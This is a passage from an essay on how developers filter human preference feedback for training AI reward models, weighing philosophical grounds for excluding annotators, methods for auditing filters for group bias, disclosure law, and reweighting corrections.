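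The main objection is that people use software to express themselves. A seller may send product descriptions through a script and still care how they turn out. A sensible reply is to ask whether the feedback reflects a person's judgment and, if so, to count that person once. Conitzer and colleagues describe a property called false-name-proofness, which means nobody can gain by using several accounts. Someone who votes from 50 accounts should lose the 49 extra votes, but removing the first is harder to justify.

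People can be insincere whatever their preferences, but anomaly tests usually detect insincerity by comparing a person's votes with other people's, so they also penalize unusual preferences. A developer that treats feedback as evidence is justified in dropping votes it can identify as insincere. The case for dropping them is weaker if feedback is meant to give people a say, because people also vote tactically in elections and their ballots still count.

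Changing how ratings are combined can sometimes make it unnecessary to exclude anyone. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves a 3, gives it 0 to lower the result. The average falls from 5 to 4, but the median is 6 either way. However, the median also doesn't reflect how strongly a sincere critic dislikes the answer.

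Careless answers are different because they may express no preference at all, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for some ratings of greetings. Mill would have accepted a filter for such answers. He wanted every voter to copy a sentence from an English book and do a sum, and he expected that the test would eventually exclude only people whose vote would not be "an indication of any real political opinion".

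A person with no view on a greeting may have a firm view on medical advice, so evidence that they answered one question carelessly is a reason to drop that answer, not all their feedback. But developers can't check every answer, and a person's record helps predict the quality of the rest. A poor record therefore justifies giving their feedback less weight, or excluding it if nearly everything in the record looks random. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse such "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback. This is a real risk when the filter shifts the result in a direction the developer already favors.

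### Competence

Competence is the most disputed ground, and philosophers have debated it at length in the case of voting. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) compares voters with a jury. If jurors convicted a defendant after ignoring the trial, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict, even if it happened to be right. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers force high-stakes decisions on them, and that testing voters would be less unjust than universal suffrage. The argument requires only that incompetent people not rule, which is a weaker demand than rule by experts.

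In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund grants that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to more power. He holds that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Everyone may agree that education improves judgment, but the educated may also share some bias that cancels out the benefit, and it is reasonable to suspect this even without proof. Correcting the group for race, class and gender doesn't rule out such a bias, because the group may still differ from other people in ways that nobody has measured.

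This "demographic objection" applies well to feedback filters. Annotators who pass a test of agreement with researchers may share the researchers' preference for long, cautious answers, and balancing them by gender and country wouldn't remove that bias. Ingham and Wiens generalize the objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that selecting voters by observed competence will often produce a biased group.

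Developers have an advantage over people who design constitutions, because they can train one reward model with the disputed feedback and another without it, and compare the results. The comparison can largely settle whether the filter helped on questions of fact, such as whether code runs. For questions of taste, someone has to judge the two models, so developers must again decide whose judgment counts.

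Brennan accepts Estlund's standard of justification and admits that a competence test may fail it, but replies that universal suffrage is even more unjust. This reply is weaker for chatbots because it relies on a right to competent decision-makers, which concerns serious decisions that governments impose by force. Nobody forces a user to follow an assistant's advice, and little depends on its tone. The argument is more persuasive for feedback on drug doses, where a bad answer could kill someone. Even there, a developer can go beyond Brennan's choice between full inclusion and exclusion by giving doubtful votes less weight.

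Mill preferred unequal weights for elections. Once a person has passed his basic tests, Mill would always give them at least one vote, but would give educated people more. In his view, having less influence than others isn't insulting, but being "made a nobody" is. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, defends a modern version that expands the suffrage as far as possible and weights votes by competence. Mill attached several conditions to his scheme, and they make a useful test for a feedback filter:

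- People must be able to understand why others have more influence.
- Anyone who can prove their competence directly must get the same privilege, even if a general rule counts against them.
- The favored group must not outweigh everybody else combined.
- Superior judgment gives nobody authority over a matter that concerns only one person.

Requiring at least three conversations as a sign of competence fails the second condition, because a one-time visitor has no way to show that a complaint was correct. The fourth condition rules out competence as a reason to ignore users' tastes in their own chats. An expert in communication may dislike jokes, but that doesn't justify removing them from answers to someone who enjoys them.

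Mill's own proposals also illustrate how a simple proxy can exclude people for the wrong reason. He accepted occupation as a rough sign of intelligence and would have denied the vote to people who received poor relief. Estlund points to the literacy tests once used in the American South, which kept poor Black citizens from voting.

Filters for competence usually measure how closely someone agrees with experts, how fluently they write or how detailed their explanations are. These at best correlate with competence, and a person can judge well without any of them. Brennan gives the example of Sally, a voter who knows nothing about the candidates but has good reason to trust her well-informed sister. An exam on the candidates would wrongly fail her. Similarly, a user who can't explain why a program crashes can still report correctly that it does.

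When a filter undervalues some speakers' feedback, the result may be what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than they deserve. A language classifier that mislabels African American English as Danish isn't prejudiced, and Fricker doesn't count innocent mistakes. But a developer who learns of the error and keeps the rule because the lost feedback seems unimportant comes much closer to Fricker's case.

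Coyne adds that groups may suffer epistemic injustice if a developer excludes them from judgments about facts, and cites the argument that the people in a situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. This is a good reason to seek out their feedback, but a weaker reason to give it extra weight, because Estlund's objection applies to giving feedback extra weight as well as to discounting it. People can also reasonably dispute that victims of injustice judge better overall.

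### Requests for harm

A rule against harmful feedback is often justified, even though it openly depends on what the person wants. If a user complains that the model wouldn't help to poison someone, the complaint is poor evidence about what makes a good answer. The user also has no claim to get their way. Mill recognizes a claim to a voice only where its use is consistent with "the safety of the whole", and Estlund's standard doesn't require a justification that unreasonable people would accept.

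The objection is that developers decide what counts as harm, and people disagree about it. In Aroyo and colleagues' safety data, the experts and the annotators often disagreed. The usual rules also detect correlates of harm, such as explicit words, a sensitive topic or an earlier refusal, so they can remove a nurse's complaint that the model refused a legitimate question about overdoses.

When feedback involves serious harm to other people, the developer can justify excluding it because almost any reasonable person would accept the exclusion. Excluding feedback is harder to justify in borderline cases, where people dispute whether something is harmful. Coyne recommends asking a representative group whether a model should take a position on a political controversy, and the same reasoning applies to these disputes.

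Even a justified rule should remove only the harmful preference. Someone who asks for a weapon design may also have asked for a shorter recipe, and their opinion of the recipe is as good as anybody's. A developer can also use the harmful request as an example of what to refuse. Jin and colleagues write that attempts to get around safety rules need careful handling but "also offer valuable information".

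### Unusual preferences

Departure from "common expectations", which Jin and colleagues list as a kind of noise, is the weakest of these grounds. It depends entirely on what the person prefers, yet filters that measure agreement or predicted popularity track it closely. Their paper describes users with unusual preferences, such as people who repeatedly ask for analogies or role-play with recurring characters. Neither habit is harmful or a sign of carelessness.

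The argument for the rule is that a general model needs one default, which shouldn't follow the tastes of a few people. But combining the votes already limits their influence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, under ideal conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda score, which is

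Borda(y) = average, over the alternatives y′, of P(y preferred to y′)

Suppose answer A explains an idea formally, B adds one analogy, and C uses only analogies. Of 100 people, 55 rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A filter then removes the 45 as unusual.

| Answer | Score with all 100 people | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A: formal | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| B: one analogy | 0.73 | 0.50 |
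| C: only analogies | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The compromise wins when everyone's votes count, because nobody ranks it last, but the majority's favorite wins once the heuristic filters out the minority's votes. The minority would never have got the model to answer only in analogies, but its votes moved the default towards something both groups could accept.

This protection depends on the training method. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. A then wins in the example even without a filter, because 55 people prefer it to each alternative.

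Most prompts have feedback from only one person, so no majority on that prompt can outvote an odd preference. This is a better defense of the rule, but a reward model also learns from similar prompts, where other people's votes can outweigh that preference. If the unusual feedback might be an attack, the developer needs evidence beyond the fact that it is unusual.

Losing a vote is also morally different from not having one. Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote Estlund as saying that a majority rules over a minority too, but that something more is involved when a system justifies itself by ranking some people's judgment below others'. A person who prefers analogies can reasonably accept being outvoted, but will find it much harder to accept having that preference dismissed as noise.

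### Cost

A lack of money or staff is unrelated to what people prefer, but feedback in some languages and writing styles costs more to use. On the evidence view, a developer may drop feedback that costs more to handle than its information is worth. Cost still matters if feedback gives people a say, since even governments can't consult everyone about everything.

A small budget justifies keeping less feedback, but it seldom determines whose feedback to keep. When developers can't ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group. Suppose that checking an item costs $1 in English and $5 in Shona. With $10,000, a developer can check 10,000 items in English, or 9,000 in English and 200 in Shona. Cutting the English sample to 9,000 increases the random error of an average by only about 5%, while the 200 Shona items may reveal a problem that no amount of English feedback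 would.

Developers can fairly reply that there are thousands of languages and that 200 items in each would cost too much. This argument is sound for a language that few of a product's users speak, but weak for one in which the developer sells the product.

### Users are not voters

One objection to all these comparisons with elections is that a chatbot isn't a government. Its users can leave, and its developer owns it. A newspaper may ignore its readers' letters, and a company may build an assistant for lawyers without asking teenagers how it should talk. Coyne argues that developers' property rights and their interest in their own reputation and speech count in favor of letting them decide, especially on matters of style. Letting them decide also keeps them clearly responsible for harm.

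Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms for voting apply to AI. Other critics doubt that adding up preferences is the right aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that approaches based on bargaining and social contracts are more politically workable when people's values conflict. If that is right, even a complete and unbiased set of votes wouldn't determine how a model should behave, and excluded people would have a stronger claim to help set the rules than to have all their feedback counted.

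The counter-argument is that some assistants are too widely used, and too hard to avoid, for ownership to justify discounting feedback. Switching to a competitor helps a dissatisfied user only if the competitor listens to different people. If most developers keep mainly English feedback, a Shona speaker who switches will probably have the same problem. Some affected people aren't users, such as a job applicant whose application an employer screens with a model.

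Conitzer and colleagues compare people with different values to a group that can't agree on a restaurant. The group can split up, and developers can likewise build several systems for people with different values. But splitting isn't always possible. If the US federal government adopts a single system, that system applies to every citizen.

Having many users doesn't by itself oblige a developer to give them a say in training, just as a popular novelist doesn't owe readers a vote on the plot. It matters more whether people can reasonably avoid the system's effects. The argument that developers are free to choose whose feedback counts is therefore most convincing for style and for specialized products with real competitors, and least convincing for public services and for contested judgments that the main assistants all make in the same way. A developer also weakens this defense by advertising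 that its model learns from all its users.

### Which exclusions are wrongful

Auditors first have to establish what the developer used the feedback for and whom the model affects. They should then judge the filtering rule as a whole, because any filter will make some mistakes. On the evidence view, a rule is wrongful if it makes the developer's estimate of its stated target less accurate than an available alternative of similar cost would. "Wrongful" here means seriously mistaken, and the people whose feedback was removed may have no grounds for personal complaint.

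If the feedback gives people a say, it is wrong for a rule to exclude people for reasons they could reasonably reject when they can't easily avoid the model or the developer has promised to listen to them. Even if the reason is acceptable, excluding them is wrong when the rule is poor at identifying whom the reason applies to and a milder measure, such as giving their feedback less weight, would be enough.

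| Ground | Wrongful on the evidence view if | Wrongful as a denial of a say if |
|---|---|---|
| Not a person | The rule removes more useful human feedback than harmful automated feedback | Real people have no practical way to get their feedback counted |
| Insincere or careless | The rule mistakes disagreement for carelessness | A few bad answers cost someone all their influence |
| Incompetent | The removed votes are better than chance and worth their cost, or the question is one of taste | The rule gives no weight where less weight would do, or ignores direct proof of competence |
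| Asks for harm | The rule also removes useful feedback on harmless matters | The developer alone settles what counts as harm in disputed cases |
| Unusual | The target is what people prefer, or the unusual answers are often correct | The preference is harmless |
| Too costly | A more varied sample would teach more for the same money | The developer serves the group and could afford a sample |

By this standard, requiring three conversations is defensible for training that needs a persona, but probably wrongful on both views for a general reward model. An English-only rule can pass on the evidence view if the model only judges whether code runs. If the rule shapes the tone and caution of an assistant that the developer sells in Spanish, it fails on both views. The developer could answer the evidence objection by showing that Spanish speakers want the same things, but they would still have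 no say.

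## How to audit a filter for bias

To judge whether a filter wrongly excludes people, an auditor needs more than the total number removed. The auditor can also find out whose feedback the filter removed, whether that feedback was usable, and whether the model became worse for those people. The audit has five steps, and almost any developer has the resources for the early ones.

### Counting survivors by group

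An attrition table shows how many people in each group remain after each filter. In the invented example below, two groups of 1,000 people go through four filters in order. Each percentage is the pass rate among the people who reached that filter.

| Filter | Group A | Group B | Ratio of pass rates (B / A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Language identification | 950 (95%) | 700 (70%) | 0.74 |
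| At least three conversations | 722 (76%) | 224 (32%) | 0.42 |
| Anomaly test | 700 (97%) | 208 (93%) | 0.96 |
| Reward-model score | 350 (50%) | 79 (38%) | 0.76 |
| All four | 35% | 8% | 0.23 |

Group B makes up half of the people before filtering and 18% of those who remain afterward. The ratios multiply because a person has to pass every filter, so several moderate gaps can combine into a very large one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which lets us assign each filter a share of the gap. On that scale, the minimum of three conversations accounts for 58% of the gap and the anomaly test for 3%, so a developer who wants to narrow the gap should start with the minimum.

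A ratio of 1 means both groups pass equally often. US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and three of these four filters fall below it. But the ratio makes mild filters look harmless. The anomaly test scores 0.96, yet it removes 7% of group B and 3% of group A. An auditor should also report removal rates.

The table also depends on the order of the filters. Someone who would fail both the language filter and the minimum appears only as a loss to the language filter, because it runs first. To correct this, the auditor can run each filter alone on the full data, then run the whole pipeline with that filter removed. Ratios are also less precise for small groups. If group B had 50 members and four survived, the overall ratio would still be about 0.23, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.59.

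Even a large and certain gap in pass rates doesn't prove wrongful exclusion. The group with the lower pass rate may include more automated accounts, in which case a good filter would remove more of it. Or the filter may remove what the developer intended, such as messages in Portuguese, and the dispute is then about the rule's aim. Equal pass rates don't prove that a filter is unbiased either, since it can pass men and women at the same rate while removing mostly lenient annotators.

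WildChat is public and includes each conversation's language and country, so anyone could make an attrition table for every rule that Jin and colleagues used except the one about meaningful feedback, which is too vague to reproduce.

### Lessons from web-text filters

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) audited ten filters that developers apply to web pages before a model's initial training. They ran the filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and used each site's "about" page to learn who had made it, where they were, and what they did.

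One language classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explained part of this gap, since 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a cluster about products and equipment that scored poorly everywhere. The researchers therefore used regression to estimate the effect of region while holding topic and length constant. Every language classifier still gave Asian pages the lowest scores. The researchers then read the paragraphs that the classifiers had rejected. Some were English text full of names, and others were in another language.

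Feedback auditors could follow the same sequence, but they should be careful about what they adjust for. If a group writes shorter messages because its members mostly use phones, adjusting for length would hide the harm a minimum-length rule does to that group.

The study also shows why it is better to measure a filter's bias than to guess it. One widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors.

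However, their audit covered only pages that had already passed a basic English filter, so it missed the people whom language filters affect most. A feedback audit should start with the data as it was before any filter ran. They also tested each filter separately, although developers usually combine them.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters, most of them meant to remove harmful text. They counted how often each filter removed mentions of well-known people. A blocklist of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A "quality" filter, trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

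These figures describe the people in the text, who usually didn't write it. An auditor could confuse the two groups in feedback as well, by counting prompts about Nigeria instead of prompts from Nigerians. Part of the gap also comes from the word list working as intended, because pornographic actor was the occupation that it and similar filters removed most often among Western women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether the quality filters removed harmful text. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of the sentences other filters had flagged as toxic, so deleting 45% at random would have removed more of the flagged ones. Feedback audits should include a similar check, because no gap between groups is justified if the filter fails at its purpose.

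### Paired tests

Groups can pass a filter at different rates because they write about different things or because they write differently. A paired test isolates the effect of how they write by sending the same content through the filter in two dialects or styles. Researchers have used this method on reward models, as described above, but it works for any filter that reads text.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of requests suitable for this audit, which the researchers wrote to study how chat models reply to different users. Each of the 287 requests appears in Standard American English and six other varieties, including African American English, Singapore English and Nigerian Pidgin. The differences can be as small as "my sister, who keep dragging me" instead of "keeps". Each request also has a version in informal Standard English. If a filter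 accepts the informal version and rejects the dialect one, informality can't be the reason.

Suppose a filter accepts both the standard and the African American English versions of 200 requests and rejects both versions of 35. It accepts only the standard version of 40 and only the dialect version of 12. The pass rates are 84% for the standard versions and 74% for the dialect versions. The evidence of bias comes from the 52 requests with different results, which should split about evenly if the filter ignores dialect. A split as uneven as 40 to 12 would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000.

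An auditor can also copy a voter's record, reverse the choices on some pairs of answers without changing the wording, and run the filter again. This works best on pairs that divide people evenly, for instance because one answer is brief and the other detailed. If the filter more often rejects the version in which the brief answers were chosen, it is selecting for taste.

Paired tests show that a filter reacts to dialect or taste, but they don't measure how many real people have their feedback excluded as a result. Activity thresholds don't depend on the text, so testing them requires invented activity histories, such as one where three conversations come from a single address and another where the same three come from two.

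### Reading what the filter removed

To estimate false exclusion, reviewers have to read a random sample of the removed feedback and judge whether it was sincere and usable. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each group and mix in some feedback that passed, so that reviewers don't know which items the filter removed.

In the example above, suppose reviewers read the feedback of 100 people the filter removed from each group. They find that 20 people in group A and 60 in group B gave usable feedback. They also find that 95% of the people who passed the filter gave usable feedback.

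| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People removed | 650 | 921 |
| Of these, estimated to have given usable feedback | 130 | 553 |
| People kept who gave usable feedback | 333 | 75 |
| Share of people with usable feedback whom the filters removed | 28% | 88% |

The last row shows the rate of false exclusion, which is much stronger evidence than the gap in pass rates. Samples of 100 are large enough here because the margins of error are only about 10 percentage points.

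The sample has to be random for this calculation to work. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences from the web and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. But the team chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the error rate across all flagged text could be quite different. The students also agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The study's questions are still a good model. The students decided whether to remove each sentence, and could then describe what harm might follow from keeping it and from removing it.

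Reviewers need to know the language or dialect of the feedback. They can judge only whether a preference makes sense in context and seems to come from someone who read the answers, not whether it is correct. When a vote comes with no explanation, they have almost no evidence for judging it.

Written reasons help auditors check a filter for bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on Meta's Community Alignment dataset, describes asking annotators to explain 28% of their choices in the main phase. The project removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed its checks. One warning sign was suspected use of AI to write explanations, which could also flag sincere people who wanted help with their English.

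A developer can also review people before excluding them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected safety ratings of AI-generated images, flagged people for inconsistency or for choosing "not harmful" unusually often. Reviewers then checked the flagged people's timing and comments for a reasonable explanation. This takes more work than automatic removal, but it prevents some errors that an audit would otherwise find later.

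### Moving the thresholds

A fixed threshold separates people who are nearly alike. An auditor can move it in small steps and see who enters and leaves.

Suppose the developer lowers the minimum from three conversations to two. Under the same Poisson model as before, the pass rate rises from 76% to 91% for group A and from 32% to 59% for group B. If the groups are equally large, about 65% of the newly admitted people belong to group B. The auditor can then compare their feedback with that of people who have exactly three conversations. If the new feedback is equally good, the higher minimum keeps out many people in group B without improving the data.

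*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which presents a training dataset that prioritizes Dutch, describes this step in practice. The curators ranked texts by their filter scores, read those close to the cutoff, and adjusted the thresholds for each source. They did so partly because a filter for Dutch might score dialects lower.

Some thresholds have no obvious correct value. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to 36.7% of pairs of similar requests. Some of those requests did differ in harmfulness, but inconsistency this common isn't limited to a few bad annotators, so a small change in the cutoff could include or exclude many ordinary annotators.

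Moving a threshold shows which people the exact number affects. It can't show whether their absence changes the model.

### Training with and without the filter

The most direct test of harm is to train one model on the filtered feedback and another with the removed feedback restored. The second model also has more data, which could improve it regardless of whose feedback it is, so a fair comparison needs a third model as a control, trained on the filtered feedback plus the same amount of extra feedback from people who passed the filter.

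The auditor should set aside some of the excluded people's feedback before training, then test all three on the prompts and choices in it. Jin and colleagues couldn't do this because every user in their test had at least ten conversations. For a reward model, the simplest measure is how often it correctly predicts a person's choice. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, since people often change their minds when they repeat a comparison.

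Kou and colleagues' training experiments show how such a test can mislead. They trained a small model several times from the same starting point, adding preference pairs that favored replies in African American English or Singapore English. Control models got the same number of extra pairs in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the total, made no measurable difference on dialect features that the added pairs had not taught. With 60,000 pairs, or 33%, the model matched users' dialects more in all four runs, but the largest gain was about four times the smallest.

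If an auditor restores a small group's feedback and sees no change, the filter may still have done harm, and a single run isn't enough to tell. Adding a larger amount of feedback also put dialect features into replies to people who had written in standard English, so the test should include people who passed the filter too.

Replies can also look the same while the model's underlying preferences differ. Kou and colleagues measured this with a "matching bonus":

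bonus = [r(dialect request, dialect reply) − r(dialect request, standard reply)] − [r(standard request, dialect reply) − r(standard request, standard reply)]

Here r is how much training raised the log probability of a reply, averaged over its tokens. The bonus is positive if training favored the dialect reply more for a dialect speaker than for someone who wrote in standard English.

Across ten families of open models, the finished models answered almost everyone in standard English. But preference training in all ten families favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American and Singapore English, after adjusting for how likely each reply was before preference training. The average difference was small, about 2% per token, and the team's preregistered analysis found a clear effect in only two families. An auditor could compare this difference between models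 trained with and without a filter, which may reveal an effect of the filter before it appears in the replies.

Retraining takes far more compute than the other steps, although a small reward model is often enough for a first check. Retraining also can't show whether people deserve a say in a model that already suits them.

### Audits of feedback filters so far

No published audit appears to have applied all these steps to a complete feedback filter. The closest studies each cover some of them. Fleisig and colleagues tested filters on known spammers and varied how many people the filters removed, but did not compare demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for demographic differences in inconsistency and found little, but did not retrain a model.

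Other research examines only the data that remains after filtering. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted words with distinct American and British forms in 21 datasets used after initial training. The American form made up 76% of the total and 80% in preference data. Without the unfiltered data, nobody can tell whether this skew came from the users, the annotators, the models that wrote the answers or a filter.

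*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) provides part of an attrition table. The project removed about 25% of its recruits through quality checks and published the demographics of the 1,095 people who remained. It did not publish the same breakdown for the roughly 365 people it removed, so readers cannot calculate pass rates by group.

### Unknown groups and missing data

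Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to. They can guess from names, locations or language, but the guesses may be intrusive and are often wrong. Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer race or gender for this reason. Even their simpler method, which located each website in the country it mentioned most, was right for only about 79% of a hand-checked sample.

Errors in identifying users' groups can make a biased filter look fairer, especially if a group is small. Suppose 1% of users belong to group B and the rest belong to group A. A program correctly labels 80% of group B but also mislabels 1% of group A as B. More than half of the users labeled B will then belong to group A. If the true pass rates are 8% for group B and 35% for group A, group B will appear to pass at 23%.

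This is a realistic problem for dialects. Kou and colleagues' dialect detectors flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in one open preference dataset, and the team warns that these detectors flag too many user requests.

Developers could ask a sample of users for personal details, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse. EU data protection law also restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion and health. An audit can avoid much of these problems by comparing groups the filter is likely to affect, such as phone users, newcomers and people who write short messages. Those comparisons wouldn't reveal every bias, but they need little new personal information.

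The removed data may also no longer exist, which helps explain why Fleisig and colleagues could use only two of 22 datasets. In some of the others, only one annotator had been removed, and no spammers had been identified in two well-known preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

A developer can count removals by rule and group while the filter runs, keep a small random sample of the feedback for reviewers, and delete the rest. This is better than keeping everything forever, because deleting feedback can protect users' privacy.

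### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely audit a filter themselves because companies publish little about their filters. Chalkidis, whose survey ran to August 2025, calls the filtering of preference data "very under-specified". The documents for Google's Gemini and Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen gave no information about whether the developers filtered this data.

The early papers from other companies gave more detail. OpenAI removed prompts that contained personal information, were near-duplicates or exceeded a length limit. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, which excluded judgments that two answers were about equally good. Meta dropped pairs of similar answers. The later documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 did not describe how the companies used human feedback.

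Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar decline in disclosure about filters for initial training. The reports for ten of the models they surveyed, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy for removing harmful text.

Some newer documents are more specific. Nie and colleagues' 2026 paper on Meta's chat characters, discussed at the start, gives several of its filtering rules. Outsiders can use published rules to test a filter on other data, but only the developer can count whose feedback it removed in practice.

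### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template from July 2025 covers all stages of training, including the later ones that use feedback. Developers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other products, and describe in general terms how they remove illegal content. The template doesn't require them to mention other filters, such as an English-only rule or a minimum of three conversations.

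The Act requires more detail in technical documentation, which regulators can request but the public can't normally see. The documentation must describe how the developer obtained and selected its data, including methods such as cleaning and filtering, and any methods for detecting bias. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

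California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, addresses filtering more directly. It requires developers of generative AI to disclose publicly whether they cleaned, processed or modified their training datasets, and why. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover feedback. But it requires only a high-level summary, so a developer might comply by stating in one sentence that it filtered conversations to improve quality.

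None of these rules requires a developer to publish pass rates by group. EU data protection law lets users ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, but one user's data can't show whether a filter removed feedback from similar people more often than feedback from others.

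## Correcting the bias a filter leaves

By the time an audit finds that a filter was biased, the developer may have deleted the feedback it removed. The developer can still reweight the feedback the filter kept, giving more weight to people from an under-represented group to restore the group's share. Pollsters do the same for groups that seldom answer surveys.

### How reweighting works

The developer estimates each group's pass rate and gives every survivor a weight of one divided by that rate. In the audit example, 350 of 1,000 people in group A survived (35%), compared with 79 of 1,000 in group B (8%). Each survivor in group A gets a weight of 2.9 and each survivor in group B a weight of 12.7, which is about 4.4 times as much. The weighted average is

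estimate = Σ (wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person prefers the longer of two answers and 0 if not. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the longer answer, so the true average is 45%. Among the 429 survivors it is 54%, and a reward model trained on them would favor the longer answer. With the weights, each group counts for half again and the estimate returns to 45%. To train on weighted data, the developer multiplies each pair's term in the training objective, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), by the weight of the person who chose.

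These weights also compensate for the spammers whom the filter was right to remove. If reviewers have sampled the removed feedback, the developer can instead base the weights on the pass rate among people who gave usable feedback. In the audit example, that rate was 72% for group A and 12% for group B, so a sincere person who passed the filter should count six times as much in group B as in group A.

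### Fewer people, more influence

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Weighting the 429 survivors based on the 35% and 8% pass rates gives only as much precision as about 258 equally weighted people and widens the margin of error by 29%. Each group B survivor's share of the total influence rises from 0.23% to 0.63%. If only four of group B's 1,000 members had survived, each would have 12.5% of the influence, and the 354 survivors would give only as much precision as about 16 equally weighted people.

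In one poll during the 2016 US presidential election, a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois at times had 30 times the average weight because the poll had so few people like him (Gelman, *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, 2016). He supported Donald Trump, and he alone pushed the poll's estimate of Trump's support among Black voters into double digits. His effect on the poll's national result was often under one percentage point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016). The distortion was much larger for the group that the weights were meant to represent, which is a problem if a reward model is supposed to learn what that group wants.

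A few votes can change the result even when votes aren't weighted. MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* reports that removing 83 of 2,575 expert evaluations changed which models ranked first.

Developers can cap the weights to limit any individual's influence, but the group then stays under-represented, which is why the pollsters refused to do it. Gelman recommends multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates a small group's opinion partly from people who share some of its characteristics, then averages the groups, weighting each by its true size. With this method, the young man's answers would have counted alongside those of other young people and other Black voters. The method can't help if a sample has too many supporters of one candidate even after adjusting for demographics.

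Reward models can also share information across groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that training a separate reward model for each group and then improving the chat model for the worst-off group did poorly when that group was a minority. Their alternative, which learns the traits that groups' preferences have in common, raised win rates by up to 20%.

### Reweighting real preferences

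Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested reweighting on PRISM, the international preference dataset. Their lottery chooses panels of 145 people who roughly match American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. People with scarce characteristics are more likely to be chosen because they are needed to fill the quotas. The team trained one model on feedback from all 1,394 annotators, weighted by their chance of selection, and another on feedback from a single panel drawn by the lottery.

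An AI judge then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons. The panel model, which used about a tenth of the data, beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

The gain from reweighting is small, and demographics may not account for all of it, because the weighted version also removed the extra influence that the unweighted version gave to people who made more comparisons. The panel's lead is harder to explain, since Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a panel has the same objective as training with the weights. They drew only one panel, so luck may have contributed to its lead. It would take several panels to show that selecting people works better than weighting them.

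The experiment was possible because PRISM records annotators' demographics, which few preference datasets do. A developer who lacks this information can't calculate the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that whether reweighting can close the gap depends on whether the weights take individual identities into account.

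### What weights can't restore

Weighting each group's messages by one divided by the group's pass rate doesn't work when the filter removes the whole group, because the pass rate is then zero. If an English-only filter removes every message in Portuguese, for example, there are none left to weight. The developer could give more weight to English messages from Brazil, but that assumes that Brazilians who write to a chatbot in English want the same things as those who write in Portuguese.

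Survivors may also differ from the people the filter removed from their own group. Suppose the filter favors people who write at length, and 80% of group B's survivors prefer the longer answer, compared with 30% of the whole group. The unweighted estimate is then 64%, while the true figure is still 45%. Reweighting increases the error, raising the estimate to 70%, because it gives more weight to group B's unrepresentative survivors.

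Large numbers don't protect against this. *Missing data as data* gives a formula for how many randomly chosen people a self-selected sample is worth:

n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

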